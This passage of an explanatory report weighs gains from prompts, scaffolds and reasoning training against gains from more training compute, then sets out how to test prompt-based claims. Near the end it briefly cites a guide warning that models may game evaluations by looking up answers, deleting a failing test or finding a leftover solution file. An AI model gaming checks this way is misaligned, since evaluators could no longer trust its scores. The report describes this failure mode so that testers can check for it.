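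Their highest figure for chain of thought, above 67, comes from a task where the model joins the last letters of two words. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model scored over 18% with written steps, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 7.6% without them, and 540 ÷ 8 is about 67. But the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.6% without steps, so about 67 times the compute added only 5 points. The ratio is large mainly because training bigger models improved performance on this task so little.

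Written steps also increase the compute needed for each answer by up to ten times. The compute a model uses per word is roughly proportional to its size, so a 62-billion-parameter model that writes ten times as much text uses about as much compute per answer as a 540-billion-parameter model that answers directly. In that case, the technique saves compute only in training.

The PaLM comparison also overstates the value of prompting, because the 540-billion-weight model was undertrained for its size. It was trained on only 1.4 tokens of text per weight, compared with almost 100 for the 8-billion-weight model. A better-trained large model would have scored higher without written steps. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate with data from Anthropic models of 52 and 175 billion weights, which they expected to be less undertrained. On seven of the eight tests, the gain from chain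 of thought was between 1.2 and 2. Most of these tests cover knowledge and common sense, where Sprague and colleagues later found that written steps barely help, so the lower figures reflect the choice of tests as well as the newer models.

On the eighth test, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, the calculated gain was only 0.05, even though chain of thought helped most there, raising the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points. The calculation failed because, without written steps, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. Davidson and colleagues call the result meaningless.

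### Four gains from one set of scores

These odd results have a common cause. If a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a technique adds g points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/b)

A technique that adds 10 points has a gain of 10 when b is 10, but a gain of 100,000 when b is 2. Wei and colleagues observed that chain of thought helps most on tasks where bigger models are only slightly better than small ones. b is small on those tasks, so the formula gives its most extreme results where chain of thought helps most.

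The value of prompting in training compute, as estimated from PaLM's GSM8K scores, depends heavily on the question asked. All of these answers except the first assume that scores follow a straight line between or beyond the published ones.

| Question | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| What is the largest model without written steps that the 62-billion model beats with them? | at least 9 |
| How much less compute would a model with written steps need to match the 540-billion model without them? | about 23 |
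| How much more compute would the 62-billion model need to match its own score with written steps? | about 200 |
| How much more compute would the 540-billion model need to do the same? | about 26,000 |

The last answer extrapolates far beyond any model Google trained, so it shouldn't be taken literally. Davidson and colleagues got similarly absurd numbers from this method and say such estimates "seem implausibly high". For Minerva, a version of PaLM trained on cleaned-up scientific papers, straight-line extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH when the model also took a majority vote among many answers. The lower bounds they prefer are safer, but they depend on which model sizes a company trained. If Google had trained no PaLM model between 8 and 540 billion weights, GSM8K would have yielded no lower bound above 1, because the 8-billion model did slightly worse with written steps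 than without them.

The effect of written steps on that smallest model also shows that a technique's gain can vary with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes such techniques from "scale-independent" ones, whose gain is the same at any amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the measured gains from better training algorithms also depend strongly on the amount of compute, as well as on which older algorithm they are compared with.

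### Selection, overlap and impossible tasks

When a benchmark offered several pairs of models to compare, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest gain, a form of the selection that inflates prompt scores. The inventors of a technique also choose the benchmarks and may prefer ones where it does well. Using lower bounds, however, biases the estimates downward. It isn't clear which bias is larger, so the individual figures could be too high or too low.

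Most of the gains are also narrow. Extra training compute usually improves a model on a wide range of tasks, whereas a prompt that helps with arithmetic may do nothing for reading comprehension. A gain of 9 on GSM8K therefore makes the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model comparable on that benchmark, but not in general, to one trained with nine times the compute.

The gains of 26 for solved examples and 9 for written steps cannot simply be multiplied to give a combined gain of 234. The two numbers come from different tests, and the techniques overlap, since Wei and colleagues put their written steps inside solved examples. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, examples rarely helped strong models that already had an instruction to reason, which suggests that a second technique can add almost nothing to the first. Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns but had too little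 data to estimate them.

No amount of training compute would let a language model without a scaffold browse the web or play Minecraft, so C′ doesn't exist for these tasks. Davidson and colleagues left the gain blank for several scaffolds for this reason. The measure is therefore least informative where the software around the model makes the greatest difference.

### When the baseline already reasons

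The models behind these estimates date from 2020 to 2023. Later models often reason unprompted, which makes the first step of the calculation ambiguous. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* found that in 16 of the 20 published comparisons it examined, the model was free to reason in the condition meant to measure direct answers.

The same study tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on competition math with its built-in reasoning switched off. When asked for only the final answer, the model still wrote long replies to 79% of the questions. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its replies to that request, but by 16.0 points over forced immediate answers. A compute-equivalent gain based on the first number would be much smaller than one based on the second, although the model and the questions are the same.

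Solved examples can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the baseline. Showing 29 open models five questions with answers but no working lowered their average accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points when they could reply at length, and raised it by 2.9 points when they couldn't. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning, cutting the share of long replies from 44% to 4%. So a technique that matched the gain from a 26-fold increase in compute on one test in 2020 can now lower scores, because it suppresses the reasoning that training has since added.

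*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in mid-2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used the curve to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and on the order of 10 times as much on two sets of math problems. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

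Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training. The estimated gains ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Roughly half of this came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer, which means a factor of about 3 for each, since gains multiply. The two contributions are hard to separate because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off. With it on, the output grew by a further factor of 10 to 20.

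Epoch AI says these estimates are rough. Few models have both known compute and comparable scores, and outsiders can only guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The curve also leaves out other improvements in training, which could make the estimate for reasoning too low. Still, the gain is broader than for most earlier techniques, since only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

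In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting improved results on grade-school math by as much as a ninefold or greater increase in training compute would have. Two years later, reasoning training produced a gain equivalent to about 10 times the training compute on harder tests. The two figures are probably similar by coincidence, because they measure different improvements. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training used a GPT-4o baseline that probably already included ordinary chain of thought, so it mostly measures what longer and better reasoning added.

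By then, the gain once credited to the prompt had become part of GPT-4o's own score, where it looks like the result of a better model. Something similar happened with instruction following. Davidson and colleagues report that a prompt raised human raters' preference for GPT-3's answers more than a 130-fold increase in size did. OpenAI then trained the model on human demonstrations and feedback. The trained model was better than the prompted one by a wide margin, and its users no longer needed the prompt.

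In an account of progress from 2020 to 2024, the same improvement can appear under prompting in an early year and under training in a later one, so adding the two would count it twice. Later experiments can't easily separate the effects of prompting and training, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

Epoch AI has also tracked the best models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since September 2024, reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year and other models by 6. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers also moved much of their effort to reasoning models in that period.

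### The figures in later reports

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, cites the 2023 estimates for 16 methods of improving models after their first training run. It says that these methods generally need less than 1% of the original training compute and improve capabilities about as much as five times more compute would. The original paper says that most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5 on particular benchmarks, and it gives no estimate for two of the 16. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the same study, puts typical gains between 5 and 30 "for relevant benchmarks". The safety report omits that restriction, so a reader could take the gain to be general.

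The report concludes that policy may need to anticipate such improvements, and that even groups with few resources could use them to make models more capable. Davidson and colleagues had similarly recommended a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. These conclusions hold without an exact figure if a change that takes few resources after release can sometimes improve performance on a dangerous task as much as a much larger training run, and there is good evidence that it can.

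The factor of 5 is much less useful for judging prompting, because only two of the 16 methods, solved examples and chain of thought, are prompting techniques. The rest include training on better data, giving the model tools and choosing among many answers.

Estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put an approximate upper limit on prompting's share of the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The paper estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to one million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, counting better training algorithms as extra compute. Improvements made after the first training run raise the total to about ten million times, so they contributed a factor of 10 to 100, or one to two of the seven factors of ten. Prompting's share must be smaller, since these improvements also include tools, scaffolds, synthetic data and methods of selecting answers.

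This limit has all the weaknesses of the gains it is based on, and nearly all the techniques it covers date from 2022 and 2023. It also treats prompting's contribution as permanent, though it may have happened only once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a ninefold gain equals about 16 months of growth in compute, and a twofold gain about five months. Training compute keeps growing after that, but prompting adds to progress again only if someone finds a better technique.

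## Prompts and scaffolds compared with better models

Compute-equivalent gains rest on rough estimates of what additional training would have done. A crossed design is more direct, because researchers run each of several models with each of several prompts or scaffolds on the same tasks. They then compare how much scores change between models with how much they change between prompts or scaffolds.

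### A two-by-two example

Suppose an old and a new model each run in a plain scaffold and in an improved one. These are invented scores in percent.

| | Plain scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 44 |
| New model | 50 | 70 |

Making both changes adds 30 points. A team that upgrades the model first gains 10 points from the model and then 20 from the scaffold, so the scaffold seems to account for 67% of the gain. A team that improves the scaffold first gains 4 points from it and then 26 from the model, so the scaffold seems to account for only 13%.

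Neither team has made a mistake. The better scaffold raises the old model's score by 4 points and the new model's by 20. Statisticians call the 16-point difference the interaction. Those 16 points appear only when both changes are in place, so no calculation can determine which change produced them. Averaging the scaffold's contribution over the two orders in which the changes can be made credits it with 40% of the total gain, but this method assigns half of the interaction to each change.

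Many studies divide up the variance of the scores instead. With one score in every cell,

variance of all scores = variance of the models' averages + variance of the scaffolds' averages + interaction

In the example, 133 = 81 + 36 + 16, so the scaffold's share is 27%, which is the fourth answer calculated from the same four numbers.

### Half the gain from a better image model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, filled in all four cells of such a table with real users. Their 1,893 participants each had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture with an image model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts. They later ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and the DALL-E 3 users' prompts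 on DALL-E 2. The table gives each combination's gain in similarity to the target, relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | Prompts by DALL-E 3 users |
|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
| Run on DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues credit about half of the total gain to the model and half to the users' changed prompts. This split assumes that the model is upgraded before the prompts change. If the prompts change first, they get 12% of the credit and the model gets 88%. The gain of 0.0020 from using the new prompts on the old model, DALL-E 2, could easily be chance (p = 0.56). DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer, mostly because they added more description, and DALL-E 2 apparently couldn't use the extra detail.

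The estimate that prompting accounts for half the gain is also imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.024 for the prompting effect implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so prompting could account for anywhere from a small part of the gain to nearly all of it.

The result transfers only partly to language models. A participant copying a picture has to describe it to the model in words, so a longer prompt supplies missing information, whereas a math problem or a bug report already contains most of the information a language model needs. The image models also did not retain earlier attempts, while a chat user can correct a poor answer in the next message. The experiment covers one upgrade in 2023, with total gains of only 0.19 standard deviations. Jahani and colleagues say that text generation and programming need separate tests.

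GPT-4's automatic rewriting of prompts erased 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, because it added details and changed the meaning of instructions that participants had chosen to match the target image. This finding probably does carry over, because it concerns what the user wants.

### METR's two comparisons

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared the gains from better prompts and scaffolds with the gains from better models. It built agents from versions of GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and questions that required web research.

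METR's simplest agent succeeded on about 5% of the tasks with the raw model from OpenAI's first training run, and on about 30% with the June 2023 version, after OpenAI's post-training. METR puts the gain at 26 points, about as much as its best agent gained when METR switched it from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then changed the agent's prompts, added tools for browsing and file editing, and had the model propose eight actions at every step, from which a second trained model picked one. Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

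The comparison favors post-training in one respect, because METR spent only a day or two writing a few-shot prompt for the raw model and thinks more work would have raised the raw model's score. METR also applied its own improvements only after OpenAI's, so their effect on the raw model is unknown. Still, the result is evidence against large, easy gains from prompting a model that has already had competent post-training. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

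In February 2026, METR tested whether AI companies' own products do better than its general-purpose scaffolds. It compared their time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it compared Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with Triframe, in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals.

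METR randomly resampled its data many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Codex did worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists, and both companies tuned them for their own models.

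Claude Code and Codex may be better in ordinary use than these figures suggest, because they are built for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also used whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit each model better in preliminary measurements, so it compared the products with a slightly stronger baseline than an average scaffold. A token limit doesn't seem to explain the result, since quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its time horizon.

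### Three scaffolds and five models

METR's 2026 test tried only two scaffolds with each model, and the pair differed between models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested every model with every scaffold and registered the predictions in advance. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The three scaffolds were a ReAct loop, one in which the model took turns as planner, actor and rater, and one in which it wrote a plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage of completed attempts that were correct, with up to three attempts at each of 86 medium-difficulty questions.

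| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 52.9 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by almost 29 points depending on the scaffold, and GPT-5.5's by about 6. Opus was 20 points behind GPT-5.5 with ReAct but 7 points ahead with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the Claude models on the easier questions, but on these harder ones Opus gained the most.

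By the variance formula, models account for 72% of the variance in this table, scaffolds for 14% and their interaction for 14%. Without Haiku, the weakest of the five models, the models' share falls to 20% and the scaffolds' rises to 56%, so whether models or scaffolds seem to matter more depends on including that one model.

How crashed attempts are counted matters just as much. About a fifth of the Opus and Sonnet attempts in the two structured scaffolds crashed, nearly all because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. The table leaves crashed attempts out. If they count as wrong answers, the largest gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points, and the models' share without Haiku rises back to 75%.

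Most of the scaffold effect also comes from the ReAct column, and ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Between those two, which had the same tools, the four strongest models' scores differed by only 2 to 11 points, and neither scaffold was consistently better. Starace had turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A written plan can replace some of that reasoning, so the structured scaffolds probably helped more than they would have in normal use.

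### Why studies disagree about the shares

Public leaderboards contain far more runs than any single experiment, but most don't include every model in every scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in Python projects. Across all the runs, the model seems to account for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so in most cases a good model can't be distinguished from a good scaffold.

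Bulut therefore selected the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds are crossed. In those runs, the model's share is 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pairing's 5%, although the scaffold's share could be from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose leaderboard crosses models and scaffolds much more fully, the shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, arguing that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, the scores of six leading models differed by at most 4.9 points in one standard scaffold, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, a new scaffold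 raised the score of HY4, a Chinese model, by 11.0 points, while changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by 5 to 6 points.

Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to models of comparable strength, which explains much of their result. Such models have similar scores, so even a modest scaffold effect will look large beside the differences between them. Bulut's SWE-bench data run from October 2023 to September 2026, when models improved greatly, and this wider range raises the model's share, as Haiku did in the GAIA table. Zhang and colleagues' claim is more useful for choosing among this month's best models, but Bulut's data are a better guide to progress over several years.

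Comparing ranges can also mislead, because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of long professional tasks, scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold, 4.9 points across five scaffolds with GPT-5.5, and 7.2 points across three scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.7. If scores follow a bell curve, these spans correspond to standard deviations of about 5.2, 2.1 and 4.3 points, so the gap between model and scaffold effects is smaller than it looks, at least for Opus.

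Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied how much performance each dollar buys. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on several benchmarks, usually in one general scaffold and one made for the benchmark. After controlling for the benchmark and the price of a run, they found that scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation than models did. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the cost.

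That result doesn't contradict Bulut's. Better models usually cost more to run, so adjusting for price removes some of the difference between models. The general scaffold also makes the model take every action by writing Python code, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on this baseline. The specialized scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely to help elsewhere.

### Swapping the scaffold or just running it again

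In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between identical runs. They ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%.

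There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks, probably because it didn't let the model continue when a reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A developer who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

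The scaffolds differed most clearly in cost. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not detectably increase the number of tasks solved.

Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve is still unsettled. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the elaborate SWE-agent beat the minimal mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 4.1 with Claude 4 Sonnet. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, lists published scores for GPT-4o between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold. With the much newer Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, scored 76.8%, and the far more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6%. Starace's result for Opus 4.7 points the other way, so the decline in the scaffold's effect may be specific to fixing bugs in code, which developers have intensively trained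 their models to do.

### Wording, tools and extra attempts

The effect of a scaffold includes more than the effect of its prompts. Gundlach and colleagues list tools, memory, calls to other models, voting among several answers and self-criticism as other parts of a scaffold, and they say their data can't separate these parts. METR's 8 points in 2024 have the same problem.

Tools, memory and extra attempts can all produce large gains without any change to the prompt's wording. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, at least one of eight independent attempts will succeed 94% of the time. A perfect method for recognizing the correct answer would therefore more than triple the score.

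Liu and Han's data allow a rough estimate of the effect of the prompt text itself. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Averaged over four models on 445 tasks, their success rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This agrees with Anthropic's report that it could cut most of Claude Code's system prompt without a measurable loss. The two products differ in many other ways, so a loss from something else could in principle offset a benefit from the longer text. But when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, or its access to the command line, the number of the hardest tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one.

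To isolate the effect of a prompt's wording, researchers have to change only the text and keep the tools, memory, number of attempts and control program fixed. Few studies of agents do this, though it is routine in research on automatic prompt optimization.

### Optimized prompts against reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared searching for better prompts with training the model further. Its method, also called GEPA, works on programs that call a model in several places, each with its own prompt. It runs the program on a few training tasks and shows a language model the transcripts, scores and any error messages. That model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts. GEPA continues to build on every version that is best on at least one validation task, so the search doesn't get stuck improving a single early winner.

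The comparison method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The scores are percentages on test questions that neither method had used.

| Task | Original prompts | Reinforcement learning | Optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
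| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA, which changes only the prompt, beat reinforcement learning by 6 points on average. It used about 1,800 to 7,100 trial runs per task, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. This is the strongest evidence in recent years that wording alone can compete with training.

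But HotpotQA and HoVer account for over 90% of the average advantage. For the second search in HotpotQA, the original prompt only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary. The optimized prompt explains that the first search has already found some of the documents and that the new query should look for the missing ones. Much of the gain therefore came from stating the task, which the original prompt hadn't done. On competition math, where the task was clear from the start, reinforcement learning did better. The reinforcement learning budget was also modest. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of trial runs.

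Their results contain another two-by-two table. The researchers took the prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini.

| | Original prompts | Prompts optimized for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 62.0 |

The prompts added 9 to 10 points to either model, and the change of model added 7 to 8 with either set of prompts. The two effects barely interacted on average, so their contributions can be separated, which is unusual, and the prompts contributed slightly more. A clear description of the task should help any competent model, which would explain why these prompts transferred when exact wordings usually don't. Both models were small, however, and using a frontier model as the second would have made the model's contribution larger.

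### Is there an overhang of unused ability?

Most of these experiments test existing scaffolds, so they can't rule out that much better prompts remain undiscovered. Some people who worry about AI safety argue that such prompts do exist. Most of GPT-3's abilities were unknown when OpenAI released it, and users discovered them over the following years. Companies now move on to the next model before anyone has studied the last one thoroughly. On this view, models have an "overhang" of ability that better prompts, scaffolds and sampling would reveal, and a model could pass a safety test even though its abilities already exceed the test's limit.

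Optimization tasks, in which an agent improves its work over many attempts, offer some support. In one such task from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt for poems that a hidden judge would rate highly, with a limited number of ratings to learn from. Without help, it often stopped with many of its ratings unused. Its final score roughly doubled when it had general advice about searching, a statement that near-perfect scores were possible, and a scaffold that regularly handed the work to a fresh copy of the model. The statement about possible scores alone tripled GPT-5.5's score, from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalized scale.

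That is a large effect for a few sentences of text. But the statement also told the agent how far it was from the best achievable result, which someone with a new problem usually doesn't know. Pressure without this information worked badly. When the scaffold only told the agent to work harder, the agent soon declared its solution optimal, and when it had to use up its ratings before finishing, it wasted them.

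The main reply to the overhang argument is that reinforcement learning now elicits most of what models can do. Developers train models on huge numbers of coding and math problems, which should bring out whatever ability the models have on such tasks, at least with a similar amount of computation per answer. More ability may remain unused on messy tasks, because their results are hard to check and developers can't train on them as effectively. The evidence roughly fits this. Elaborate scaffolds add little to recent models' performance at fixing bugs, and the large gains from prompts come from an open-ended search and from programs whose original prompts left out part of the task.

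A proper test would give a model from 18 months ago the best prompts and scaffolds found since, then compare its scores with those of today's models. *Beyond the Model* reports scores that allow a small version of this comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in the minimal scaffold and 62.4% in the elaborate one. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three months later, got 64.9% and 69.0%. The elaborate scaffold therefore added 9.6 points to the older model's score, while switching to the newer model in the minimal scaffold added 12.1. The newer model gained a further 4.1 points from the elaborate scaffold.

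## What a prompt-based result must show to count as evidence

The fair way to test a prompt depends on the claim being made, because the same experiment can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of a theorem on the fortieth prompt a researcher tries. The model can evidently prove the theorem, but its success is little reason to think the fortieth prompt is better than the first.

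### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| This model can do the task | One success that someone has verified | Overlooking help from the prompt or the tools |
| This model can't do the task | A long, recorded search for a prompt that works | Stopping after a few prompts |
| This prompt works better here | A comparison on held-out questions of the same kind, with the same model | Reporting the score used to choose the prompt |
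| This technique works better in general | Gains with several wordings, tasks and model families | Testing one wording on one model |
| This model beats that one | Equal work on both models' prompts | Tuning the prompts for only one model |

A single success can show that a model can do a task, as long as luck, memory and outside help can't explain it. A correct answer to one multiple-choice question isn't enough, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A new proof or a working program is very hard to produce by luck, and it is still correct if 39 other prompts failed. The tester still has to check how the model produced it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists several ways to score well without solving the task. A model may look up the answers online,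 remove a failing test or find a solution file left in the test environment.

Showing that a model can't do a task is much harder than showing that it can. If a model fails 100 independent attempts with one prompt, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 3%, but another prompt could still work. A tester who tried only plain prompts on GPT-3 would have missed most of the math ability that "Let's think step by step" brought out. A tester can therefore report only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts tried, and the report needs to list them. Crashes, refusals and unreadable replies need to be counted separately, since they may be faults of the test or choices by the developer.

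For comparisons between models, the same guide recommends scoring every model's answers by the same rules. The prompt should also stay the same if the aim is to learn how that particular prompt performs. If the aim is to learn what each model can do, the evaluator should look equally hard for a good prompt for each one.

### A sound test, in order

A researcher should first write a plan that states the claim, the models, the type of question, the smallest gain that would matter, the prompts and the scoring rule. The plan should also say how to treat crashes and which comparisons count as the main result. Registering it before collecting test scores makes later changes visible. Pilot runs are fine if they use questions that are not in the test.

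Researchers need to try as many wordings of the baseline prompt as of the new technique, choose among them by the same method, and give both the same instructions about the format of the answer.

The final test of a claim about a prompting technique must include several wordings of the technique, preferably written by different people. The report should give the result for each wording, not just the best one. A claim about one exact prompt doesn't need multiple wordings.

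Repeated runs separate the effect of a prompt from chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how much they help in a simple case where a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

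Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for sampling repeated answers. In Miller's example, the model would then give its likelier answer every time, so repeats would add no information and the variance would stay at its single-answer level. Models hosted on a company's servers can also give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, partly because of how the company groups requests.

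The final scores must come from held-out questions. The network's guide suggests splitting a benchmark into three parts: two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the benchmark for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20–30% to be used once, for the reported result. The guide describes tuning on the reported questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

These percentages may leave too few questions for the final test. A 1,000-question benchmark would keep only 200 to 300 for it, enough to detect a difference of 5 to 6 points between two similar prompts but not one of 2 points. The guide acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions is what matters. Reversing the proportions would often be better for comparing a few prompts.

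A general claim also needs tests on models from several developers, because a technique can help one model family and not another. Vaugrante and colleagues found this with re-reading and therefore recommend testing a variety of models. Including at least one model released after the technique is a good precaution.

Testing more models and prompts means making more comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. If a technique does nothing, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. When *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, applied a correction to a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant.

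Two extra comparisons can reveal a faulty test procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be chance, and also tests changes with a known effect. A prompt study could similarly compare the baseline prompt with itself, then with a version that omits necessary information. If the first comparison shows a gain or the second shows no loss, the procedure's other results aren't trustworthy.

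The researcher should report how many extra tokens and how much extra money and waiting time the technique requires, along with the number of labeled questions used for tuning. A technique that adds 2 points to the score but doubles the length of every answer may be a worse use of resources than running the plain prompt several times or using a slightly better model.

### How many questions are enough

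When a model answers the same questions with two prompts, the useful information is in the questions that it gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other. If d is the share of such questions and δ is the difference in accuracy that the researcher hopes to detect, the number of questions needed is

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

This follows from a more general formula in Miller's paper. Each question scores +1 if only the new prompt gets it right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is close to d, so the standard error of their average is √(d/n). A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to detect a true difference 80% of the time, that difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)².

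Suppose two prompts disagree on 10% of questions and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 2,000 questions. If each prompt were tested on a separate set of questions and accuracy was about 70%, d would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the researcher would need about 8,200 questions for each prompt. Using the same questions removes the chance that one prompt gets an easier set, which is why *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally.

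| Questions on which the prompts disagree | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,930 | 630 |
| 30% | 23,550 | 5,890 | 940 |

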